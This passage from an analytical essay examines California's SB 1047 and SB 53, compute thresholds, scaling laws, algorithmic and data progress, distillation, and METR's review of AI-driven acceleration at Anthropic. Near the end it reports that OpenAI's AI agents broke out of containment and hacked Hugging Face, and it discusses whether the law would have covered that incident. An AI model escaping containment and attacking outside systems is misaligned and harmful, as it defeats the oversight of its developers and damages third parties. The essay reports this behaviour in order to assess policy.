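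They also denied that the bill replaced testing with compute, since compute only determined who had to test. Jack Clark of Anthropic described the core of the bill as requiring developers to produce meaningful safety policies for their most powerful systems, with some way to check that they follow them. This reply answers the charge that the bill ignored actual risks, but it doesn't address the cheap virus model, whose developer would never have had to test it.

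Their remaining argument was political. A bill that also covered small models would have affected thousands more companies, and opponents were already saying that SB 1047 threatened startups. Mowshowitz thought a broader bill was more likely to be vetoed, and he was almost certainly right. Samuel Hammond, who had criticised the bill's details, predicted that opponents would regret passing up the chance for a narrow approach.

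Mowshowitz looked to financial markets for evidence on whether the bill threatened the industry. On 17 September, the day Newsom voiced his doubts, the odds on the betting site Polymarket that he would sign the bill fell from 46% to 20%. Technology share prices did not move noticeably that day or on the first trading day after the veto. If investors had expected SB 1047 to slow AI down a lot, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia should have risen on both days. This is decent evidence against a large effect on the big listed companies, but weak evidence about startups and open-source projects, which have no share price.

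### Whether Newsom meant it

Several supporters did not believe the reasons Newsom gave in his veto letter. Mowshowitz suspected that concern for industry, lobbying or Newsom's presidential ambitions explained the veto, and Piper blamed lobbyists. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, attributed its failure to "the deep pocketed tech industry" in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

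Newsom's earlier remarks give this view some support. Twelve days before the veto, he warned of a "chilling effect" and said of California's position in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that", according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). Covington & Burling noted that he was particularly worried about the open-source community. Those worries would not lead someone to want a wider bill, yet the letter faults SB 1047 for being too narrow and mentions innovation only in passing. The San Francisco Standard's *Gov. Newsom vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Wiener said afterwards it would have been helpful to hear the governor's views before the veto.

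The evidence that money influenced the veto is weaker. The Los Angeles Times found that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. It also found that Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, but that sum covered dozens of policies besides SB 1047. The donations and lobbying show that the companies had access to the governor, but not that this access changed his decision.

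The industry was also divided. Anthropic had told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk supported it. Newsom was evidently willing to regulate AI companies to some degree. He signed 17 other AI bills within about a month, including one that requires developers to publish information about their training data, and he signed Wiener's SB 53 the following year.

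Most likely, Newsom was more worried about California's AI industry than his veto letter shows, and the bill's omission of small models did not decide the veto. If so, the letter is a poor guide to his motives. The bill would not have covered the virus model, whatever his motives were.

### The bill as evidence

SB 1047 is useful evidence of how definitions fare in politics. The 10^26 compute threshold survived every amendment, but the benchmark clause and the exemption for safe models, which both depended on judgements about capability, did not. Opponents could call "similar performance" vague, but they couldn't object to a numerical threshold on those grounds. Critics instead called the threshold too crude.

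The veto is weak evidence that legislators reject compute thresholds, since majorities in both houses had voted for one. Overriding the veto would have required two-thirds of each house. The bill's final vote met that requirement in the Senate, with 30 of 40, but was six votes short in the Assembly, with 48 of 80.

Some of the objections to SB 1047 still come up in debates over newer AI policies. In 2026, the R Street Institute cited Newsom's own demand for "empirical evidence and science" when it criticized an order he had signed that March on the state's AI purchases. Critics can object that almost any rule about future models lacks such evidence, whether the rule is based on training compute or capabilities.

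Because SB 1047 was vetoed, no developer wrote a protocol under it and no auditor checked one, so we cannot know whether the rule would have worked. Companies might have kept their training runs just under $100 million, or Meta might have stopped publishing its largest models, or neither might have happened. The state's first revision of the compute figure would have given an early indication of whether regulators could keep such a threshold up to date.

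## Do capability gains come from data, compute or model design?

A rule on one input limits what AI models can do only as far as their abilities depend on that input. A cap on training compute would also cap capability if capability came almost entirely from compute, but if better data or training methods matter more, developers can keep improving their models without reaching the cap. SB 1047 selected models by compute and cost, so its usefulness would have depended on how closely a model's abilities track those two measures.

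Researchers study this question by running controlled experiments on small models or by fitting equations to past results from large ones. Their results often conflict, partly because people use "algorithmic progress" to mean several things.

### What size buys

The effect of size is the best understood. When a developer keeps the design and the kind of data fixed and only makes the model and the dataset larger, the pretraining loss falls along a predictable curve:

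L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the loss from having too little data. A and B scale those two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly the terms shrink as the model or the dataset grows.

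Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this equation in 2022, in the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, and estimated α at 0.3392 and β at 0.2849. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the equation to 240 data points from the original work and found that the published values of E and β were significantly off. They estimated α at 0.3478 and β at 0.3658.

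The correction changes how a developer should divide additional compute between model size and training data. With a hundred times more compute, the 2022 exponents imply about 8 times more parameters and 12 times more tokens. The corrected exponents imply 10.6 times more parameters and 9.4 times more tokens, which is close to the equal growth that Hoffmann's team had already recommended. The equation has otherwise held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tried three ways of counting the models' parameters and got nearly the same fit each time.

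A developer with 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute could train a smaller model on more data or a larger model on less. In the corrected fit, E is about 1.817, A is 482 and B is 2,085.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 350 billion |
| Training compute | 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Loss from too few parameters | 0.082 | 0.050 |
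| Loss from too little data | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| Total loss, including E | 1.974 | 1.992 |

The smaller model, which has the dimensions of Chinchilla, performs better with the same training compute. The larger model would need to train on about 540 billion tokens to match it, which would take 55% more compute. So two models trained with the same compute can differ in performance even when design and data quality are held constant.

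Parameters and data can replace each other only up to a point. With unlimited data, the 70-billion-parameter model's loss would still never fall below about 1.899. Returns diminish even when both grow together. Multiplying compute by ten and splitting the increase evenly between parameters and data removes only about a third of the loss above E.

The equation's constants depend on the model's architecture and training data. A new architecture or a cleaner dataset changes them, which can let a developer reach the same loss with less compute.

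### How quickly compute requirements fall

Researchers usually express the gain from a better method as a multiplier. If a new method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach the performance that an old method reached with 10^23, the gain is tenfold.

In the best-known estimate, Anson Ho and co-authors (2024) analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and concluded that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) converts this to an efficiency gain of 2.83 times a year, or about 22,000 times over the whole period.

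Ho then led a newer estimate that is about twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then had to work out how much capability compute buys when nothing else changes. For this they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. On average, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) raised the score by 0.168 units. Leading models were meanwhile improving by 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra compute explained. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore:

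e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The sixfold figure relies heavily on those twelve Llama models. Llama 2 alone gives a gain of fourfold a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold, a difference that Ho and colleagues could not explain. Their estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold. If sixfold is right, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP a year from now, so a fixed compute threshold could miss later models that are just as capable.

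The same numbers suggest that a little over half of the rise in frontier scores, which was about 0.55 units a year, came from efficiency and the rest from more compute. But Ho and colleagues' estimate for efficiency ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or about a fifth to nine-tenths of the total, so the data don't support a precise split.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, the design used in almost all current language models, and removed one improvement at a time. Most improvements gave a gain of less than twofold, and all of them together gave less than tenfold.

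They found most of the missing gain in two changes whose value grows with scale. The first was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token after another, to transformers. In their experiments, a transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The advantage grows to 352-fold when extrapolated to 2023 compute levels. The second was replacing the rules for balancing parameters and data that Jared Kaplan and others published in 2020 with Hoffmann's, which adds a factor of 3.7. Other changes add a factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold, or a 2.1-fold gain per year.

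This is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the result a lot. The total is also lower than the 2024 estimate by a factor of 6.5. Still, the finding that transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do is convincing, because it appears directly in the measurements.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady supply of new ideas comes from a few old ones that yield larger gains as developers add compute. A limit on compute would then slow efficiency gains as well, so it would affect capabilities more than one would expect from the sixfold figure. Small developers would also benefit less from published methods than one would expect from the yearly averages.

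### The dispute over catch-up

For concerns about dangerous abilities spreading, the relevant measure is the rate of catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to reproduce an ability falls once some model has it. Catch-up can be much faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers know that the goal is reachable and can learn from the leader's outputs.

One estimate for 2023 to 2025 put catch-up at between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. It tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach each of several capability levels, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold.

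Critics pointed out that results for single levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, which casts doubt on the method. They also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had made later progress look faster than it was. Removing both lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, so this objection mostly failed. A stronger objection is that developers increasingly tune their models to popular benchmarks. Newer models also use more compute for each answer, which offsets some of the compute saved in training.

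The two sides ended up closer than their argument suggests. Both accepted that threefold is too low for catch-up, and the main critic's own forecast for one model implied a fall of about 13-fold in a year. An estimate of 10-fold to 20-fold seems reasonable, but it is very uncertain.

### Better data or better design

"Algorithmic progress" is a misleading name, because most estimates of it include data. Ho and colleagues, for example, treat a training recipe as algorithms and data together, so their method records a gain in efficiency even if a developer only filters its web pages more carefully. Ho's research group, Epoch AI, acknowledges in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that most software progress might come from better data. Beren Millidge had argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), although he thought new architectures and optimizers were beginning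 to matter more.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effects of data and model design separately. For model design, they followed openly published recipes from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2, including the accumulated changes to architecture and optimization. For data, they started with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and ended with UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection from 2025 whose makers used a trained classifier to select the pages most likely to improve a model. Data accounted for most of the improvement. However, they worked at a small scale and studied only pretraining, and they call it naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered.

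Gundlach and colleagues attribute a much smaller gain to data, a factor of three at most, an estimate they took from other studies. One of those studies claimed a tenfold gain for its own new dataset, but found that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

Some of the apparent disagreement between these results comes from the periods they cover. Gundlach and colleagues start in 2012, so their total includes the invention of the transformer, the largest single gain in design. Patel and Han start after it. The choice of measure also matters, because Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text, while developers choose data largely to improve performance on reasoning and knowledge tasks. A model trained on more textbooks may answer exam questions much better without being much better at predicting ordinary web pages.

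GPT-2 offers a useful check. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train it in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, suggests how the saving might break down:

- 6 times from cheaper hardware
- 5 times from better architecture and learning methods
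- 2.5 times from running the hardware more efficiently
- 8 times from better data

These factors are informed guesses, chosen to fit the known total. They make data the largest single source, followed closely by design. Better data has probably contributed at least as much as better architecture to pretraining gains since 2019, but probably not to gains over the whole period since 2012.

Better data is also expensive. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on Patel's website, describes companies that hire specialists to write example solutions and grading guides, including people who convert legacy documents into polished Word files. Each skill needs hundreds of experts. This spending goes to salaries and contracts, so very little of the work appears in a count of training operations.

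### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Most of the estimates above concern pretraining, which is no longer the only source of progress. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American developers now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch estimates reported by Transformer, but was still the better model. Had OpenAI kept to its earlier scaling pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz concluded from OpenAI's published loss figures that the company's gains between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

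Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues report a 2025 estimate by Ho and a co-author that the move to such models was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute. These models also cost more to use, because writing thousands of tokens of reasoning takes more computing power for every question.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of capability. On three of them, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times faster than other models. Those three lean towards mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for it, so this is weak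 evidence of a limit.

Epoch could not say how much of the acceleration came from training and how much from thinking time. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing power per answer within the same few months. The difference matters for a law because reinforcement learning adds to a model's training compute and thinking time doesn't. A company may get noticeably better results by letting a finished model think for ten times longer, without using any more training compute.

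Reinforcement learning also makes compute and data hard to separate. *The sample efficiency black hole* describes it as a way of turning compute into good data, because the model's own successful attempts become its training material. The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds at the start, so it depends on pretraining and on human examples. Millidge likewise says that reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because pretraining on better data had made them good enough to earn some reward.

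### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can avoid much of this expense by distilling a better model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a small model on 800,000 examples that its most powerful model had produced. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times. The large model had acquired these skills through costly reinforcement learning, and the small one learned a good part of them by imitating it.

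Developers also distil from their competitors' models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated how much Chinese developers gain from distillation. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, explains the reasoning. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times more computing power than the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The Institute used evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. The remaining lead roughly matches the seven months by which Epoch finds Chinese models have trailed on average. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft likewise told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without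 distillation.

The first step of the calculation is plausible. A 13-month lead from 16 times more compute implies that a year of progress at the frontier is equivalent to a 13-fold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in the compute of notable models, and multiplying that by the old threefold efficiency estimate gives about 12. The second step is less certain because public evidence on distillation is scarce.

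ChinaTalk's author suspects that the true benefit of following the leaders is larger. A company that waits a few months can buy the same specialised datasets and training tasks for much less, and adopt methods the leaders have already proved. But distillation may be getting harder. Early evidence from Anthropic suggests that its new protections have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though the company expects attackers to find ways around them.

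Distillation weakens the link between a model's own training compute and its abilities more than any other technique discussed here. A distilled model's knowledge took a great deal of compute to produce, but the developer of its parent model did that training. If a law counts only the operations used to train the final model, as the European Commission does when it leaves out the parent model, a distilled model can appear harmless compared with a parent that has similar abilities but took much more compute to train.

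### Why the shares do not add up

Capability gains cannot be split into fixed shares, such as 50% compute, 30% data and 20% design, because the value of each improvement depends on the others. Gundlach and colleagues trained a model with all the improvements they tested and found a 7.9-fold gain, well below the 21.7-fold they got by multiplying the separate gains. Some of the improvements apparently solve the same problem, and a model benefits from solving it only once.

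Some improvements do little on their own. Reinforcement learning achieves almost nothing on a poorly pretrained model, and a well-pretrained model may never learn to solve long problems without reinforcement learning. When an ability requires both, removing either one eliminates it, so an analyst could attribute the whole gain to either.

Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but it shows no progress relative to ordinary transformers because it is always twice as efficient as they are. The entire gain over LSTMs comes from scale, since nobody invents anything during those years.

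Some estimates may also count the same improvement twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that some of this is really growth in compute. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips, and the larger network lowers this to 40%. Its engineers then restore the 60%, which they could fairly call a 1.5-fold gain. But the company's total compute already reflects that gain, so an analyst who multiplies compute growth by efficiency growth would count it twice. The essay's author admits having no experience of training language models, and Amodei has plenty, so the criticism is best taken as a warning about definitions.

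### The acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed recent evidence comes from METR's review of Anthropic, which ran from August to October 2026 and gave METR's staff access to data on training compute and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

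According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human staff.

METR was explaining why the pace changed, so compute may have contributed as much as before. Suppose compute had supplied 45% of each year's progress, roughly what Ho and colleagues' figures imply for the industry. If the pace doubled and compute's contribution stayed the same, its share would fall to about 23%. Compute would still matter a lot, but a regulator who watched only training compute would have had no sign that the pace had changed.

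The doubling is uncertain. It depends mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, where scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

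Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the exact causes would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster." He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

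The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and nobody credited AI assistants then because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. METR partly allows for this, since it thinks causes other than AI assistance played a large role in late 2025.

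The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A late benefit from reinforcement learning would raise the pace of progress once, and the pace would then hold steady. If AI assistance is the main cause, each better model helps to build the next, and progress could keep getting faster. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the following twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in that conclusion.

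## How well does training compute identify dangerous models?

Compute is one of several things that make a model capable, and its relative contribution changes over time. A legislator who writes a compute trigger therefore assumes that most of the dangerous models will be among those trained with the most compute. Heim and Koessler argued for that assumption in detail in 2024.

### A first filter

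Heim and Koessler wanted a compute threshold to identify the general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. They did not claim that compute measures danger. Developers would notify the regulator and test the models, and the results would help decide which safeguards were necessary. They thought a law could require some precautions based on compute alone, but should let developers drop any that proved unnecessary. They wrote that most of the rules in a full system of AI regulation should not depend on training compute.

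A first filter has to work early and with little effort, which rules out most other measures. The number of users is unknown before release, and nobody can test a model before it is trained. Compute is suitable because developers can estimate it before training starts and because it correlates with capability. Heim and Koessler would add other measures later in the process, such as capability tests to identify the most capable models and user numbers to identify the most widely used.

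Training cost rises with compute, so a compute threshold also spares small developers. At the price assumed earlier for SB 1047, 10^18 operations per dollar, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $10 million and one of 10^26 costs $100 million. Under a capability trigger, startups would lack the certainty that SB 1047's supporters valued, and this may be the best argument for using compute.

Their claim that compute thresholds are hard to evade is less convincing. They reason that a developer who trains with less compute will generally get a weaker, and so safer, model. This is true for a fixed design and training method, as they acknowledge. They regard better methods as gradual progress rather than evasion, but such methods can still cause a regulator to miss a dangerous model, whatever its developer intended.

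Sasha Rosenthal-Larrea and Lucille Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, predict in *Beyond FLOPs* that a threshold would lead some developers, purely for regulatory reasons, to choose designs that need less compute. Others might stop training just below the threshold and release models that are more biased and error-prone than necessary. The second concern seems exaggerated. By the corrected Chinchilla equation, a developer who stops at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^26 forgoes a reduction of less than 2% in the loss that training can still remove. Cutting a much larger planned run short would harm the model more, but the company would also have more to lose by doing so.

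### Hooker's critique

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that thresholds written into law were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", a passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes.

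Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raised some relevant challenges but neglected the purpose of thresholds and described existing rules inaccurately. They were right about that purpose. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise describes thresholds as a way to preselect models for evaluations, reporting and monitoring, and calls them "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". If compute is used only to decide who must run tests, it needs only a rough correlation with risk.

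But missing a dangerous model is a worse mistake for a first filter than catching a harmless one. Tests will clear a harmless model at some expense to the developer, but nobody has to test a model that the filter misses, so no later stage can correct the mistake. Hooker's objection is therefore strongest where dangerous models need little training compute.

One way this can happen is through compute spent when someone uses the model. Besides letting it think for longer, a user can have it make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model finds a working way into a computer system in 2% of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

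1 − (1 − 0.02)^n

A model with a 2% chance of completing a task in one attempt has about an 87% chance of completing it at least once in 100 independent attempts, even though its training compute is the same. Repeated attempts suit hacking because the attacker can see which one worked. They would help much less with a biological weapon, since someone with 100 different laboratory protocols has no easy way to find the right one.

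Some models gain more than others from extra attempts and longer reasoning, because developers train them specifically to reason at length. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they achieve when given a lot of compute per question. Legislators could compensate for equal gains by lowering the threshold, but a lower threshold can't fully account for these differences between models.

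In 2024, Heim and Koessler acknowledged that pretraining compute does not fully determine a model's capabilities, citing estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. By those figures, an improved model pretrained with between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP could match an unimproved one pretrained with 10^26. They still preferred to count pretraining alone, partly because the known scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute rather than the total.

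### How a fixed threshold ages

Better methods also wear down a fixed threshold year by year. If a capability takes C₀ operations today, and developers need g times less compute each year to reach it, then after t years it takes:

C = C₀ / g^t

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in 2024, in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The table uses Ho and colleagues' newer estimate of a sixfold yearly gain and the older estimate of roughly threefold.

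| | Sixfold gain each year | Threefold gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 2025 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2026 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2027 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | 15 months | 25 months |

At either rate, a company that reproduces the capability in 2025 uses an amount of training compute well below a threshold of 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 covers such models for only a year or two longer.

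The calculation assumes the yearly gain is steady, although the estimates behind it vary widely. It also assumes that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls at the same rate as the compute needed for general performance on benchmarks. The compute needed for hacking may fall faster, because a computer can check the results, so developers can use reinforcement learning. The compute needed for practical laboratory skill may fall more slowly, because little of that skill is written down.

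The table also assumes that every developer knows the best methods. A startup without the leading laboratories' unpublished techniques would need more compute than the table shows. A company that can learn from a stronger model's outputs might need much less. At a catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, reaching the capability would take only 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year.

Finally, the same capability may become less dangerous over time. If software companies fix most of the flaws that a 2024 model could find, a later model with equal skill poses less of a threat. Heim and Koessler cite such adaptation as a reason regulators might raise a threshold instead of lowering it.

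They also point to the number of developers affected. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so more and more models cross any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more models added each year than the year before. Over time, a fixed threshold can cover too many models and still miss more of the dangerous ones.

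Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the law is for. Legislators who want to cover every model that could, say, help to cause an epidemic have to lower it as methods improve, while those who want to cover only the few most advanced models have to raise it as training runs grow. People who argue about the number often already disagree about the law's purpose.

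California's legislators knew that their compute threshold might become inadequate. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The Legislature chose the narrower scope partly for political reasons, since a California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exclusion of foundation models below the threshold among the changes made to address opposition. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that the law requires the California Department of Technology to assess by January 2027 whether the definition of a frontier model still fits the technology.

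### Two kinds of error

Any threshold will miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes defining a frontier model as a choice between drawing the boundary too broadly and too narrowly. Raising a compute threshold catches fewer harmless models but misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

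In a hypothetical population of 100 models, ten used more than 10^26 FLOP in training, and six of those are dangerous. Thirty used between 10^25 and 10^26, and six of those are dangerous. The other sixty used between 10^24 and 10^25, and two of those are dangerous.

| Threshold | Models covered | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 40 | 2 | 28 |
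| 10^24 FLOP | 100 | 0 | 86 |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 brings in six more dangerous models and 24 more harmless ones, or four harmless models for each dangerous one. Lowering it again to 10^24 brings in 29 harmless models for each dangerous one. Whether either step is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is. A missed model might contribute to a mass-casualty attack, while a needlessly covered one takes up its developer's time and money.

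The burden of covering harmless models depends on the duties that the threshold triggers. If developers above it only have to notify a regulator and run some tests, covering 24 models unnecessarily is a small burden compared with the benefit of catching six dangerous ones. If they must also hire auditors and delay every release by three months, the burden is much larger. A legislature can therefore set a low threshold for light duties and may want other evidence before it imposes heavy ones, which is close to what Heim and Koessler proposed.

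Legislators need more information about models, such as the type of data they were trained on, to reduce both errors. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one. The US Treasury's rule on investments in Chinese AI companies prohibits certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for biological data. The hypothetical virus model that SB 1047 would have missed, trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, exceeds both biological thresholds. Lowering the general threshold enough to cover it would also have covered many ordinary chatbots.

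Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who list these figures, point out that the EU and American regulators chose different general thresholds without explaining why. Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at either 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Both are round numbers, and legislators have had little evidence about which models fall above or below them because companies usually keep their training compute secret.

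### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said these included some that had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used, and that compute was a worse guide to frontier progress than people expected because many recent gains had come from better algorithms.

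Legislators chose the 10^26 threshold to identify the most capable models, but in 2026 some frontier models fell below it. Most other models did too, which would mean little by itself because Anthropic also sells small, cheap models that nobody would expect to need that much compute.

McCandlish gave no total for any particular model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the frontier models took 9 × 10^25 FLOP or 2 × 10^25. The result could also depend on what Anthropic counted. For instance, leaving out the compute used to write synthetic training data would give a lower total than the European Commission's method. The disclosure also covers only Anthropic. McCandlish said he had no access to other developers' figures, although he believed Anthropic trained more efficiently than its peers. If so, the threshold may work better for other developers.

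McCandlish's disclosure is fairly credible despite its lack of detail, because he used it to argue for rules that would cover more of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic could benefit from a reputation for efficiency, but McCandlish also acknowledged that publishing the information would help competitors.

SB 53's compute threshold can miss a capable model even when the law covers its developer. Anyone who has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer under the law, but some duties apply only to models above that threshold. A large developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A company could therefore release a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations without having to publish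 a report, even if that model were more capable than one it had trained with 2 × 10^26.

McCandlish called compute an important foundation for AI research but said regulators should look beyond the size of individual training runs, to what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. A company can use enormous amounts of compute on experiments to learn how to train its next model with little compute. A threshold for individual models would count the final training run but leave out most of those experiments.

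### The Hugging Face hack

In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on 10^26 FLOP alone.

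If he is right, this is a serious failure of scope. A frontier law should cover a model capable of breaking into an outside company, and the compute trigger missed it. But SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident could also have excluded the hack. The definition covers a loss of control that results in death or bodily injury, theft of a model's parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception against its developer to defeat safety controls. A hack that injured nobody might meet none of these conditions, however much compute was used to train the model.

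If the model was below 10^26 FLOP, California needs a lower threshold or a different trigger. If the hack was not serious enough to count as a critical incident, a lower threshold would not help, and the state needs a broader definition of an incident.

Wiener told Pho that Newsom had been wrong to veto SB 1047 in 2024 in favour of a narrower law. SB 1047 defined safety incidents more broadly than SB 53 and did not require an injury, so it might have required OpenAI to report the hack if the model was large enough. But both used the same compute threshold, so if SB 53 did not apply because of compute, SB 1047 would probably not have applied either. The benchmark clause that Wiener removed from SB 1047 in 2024 would have been more likely to cover the model.

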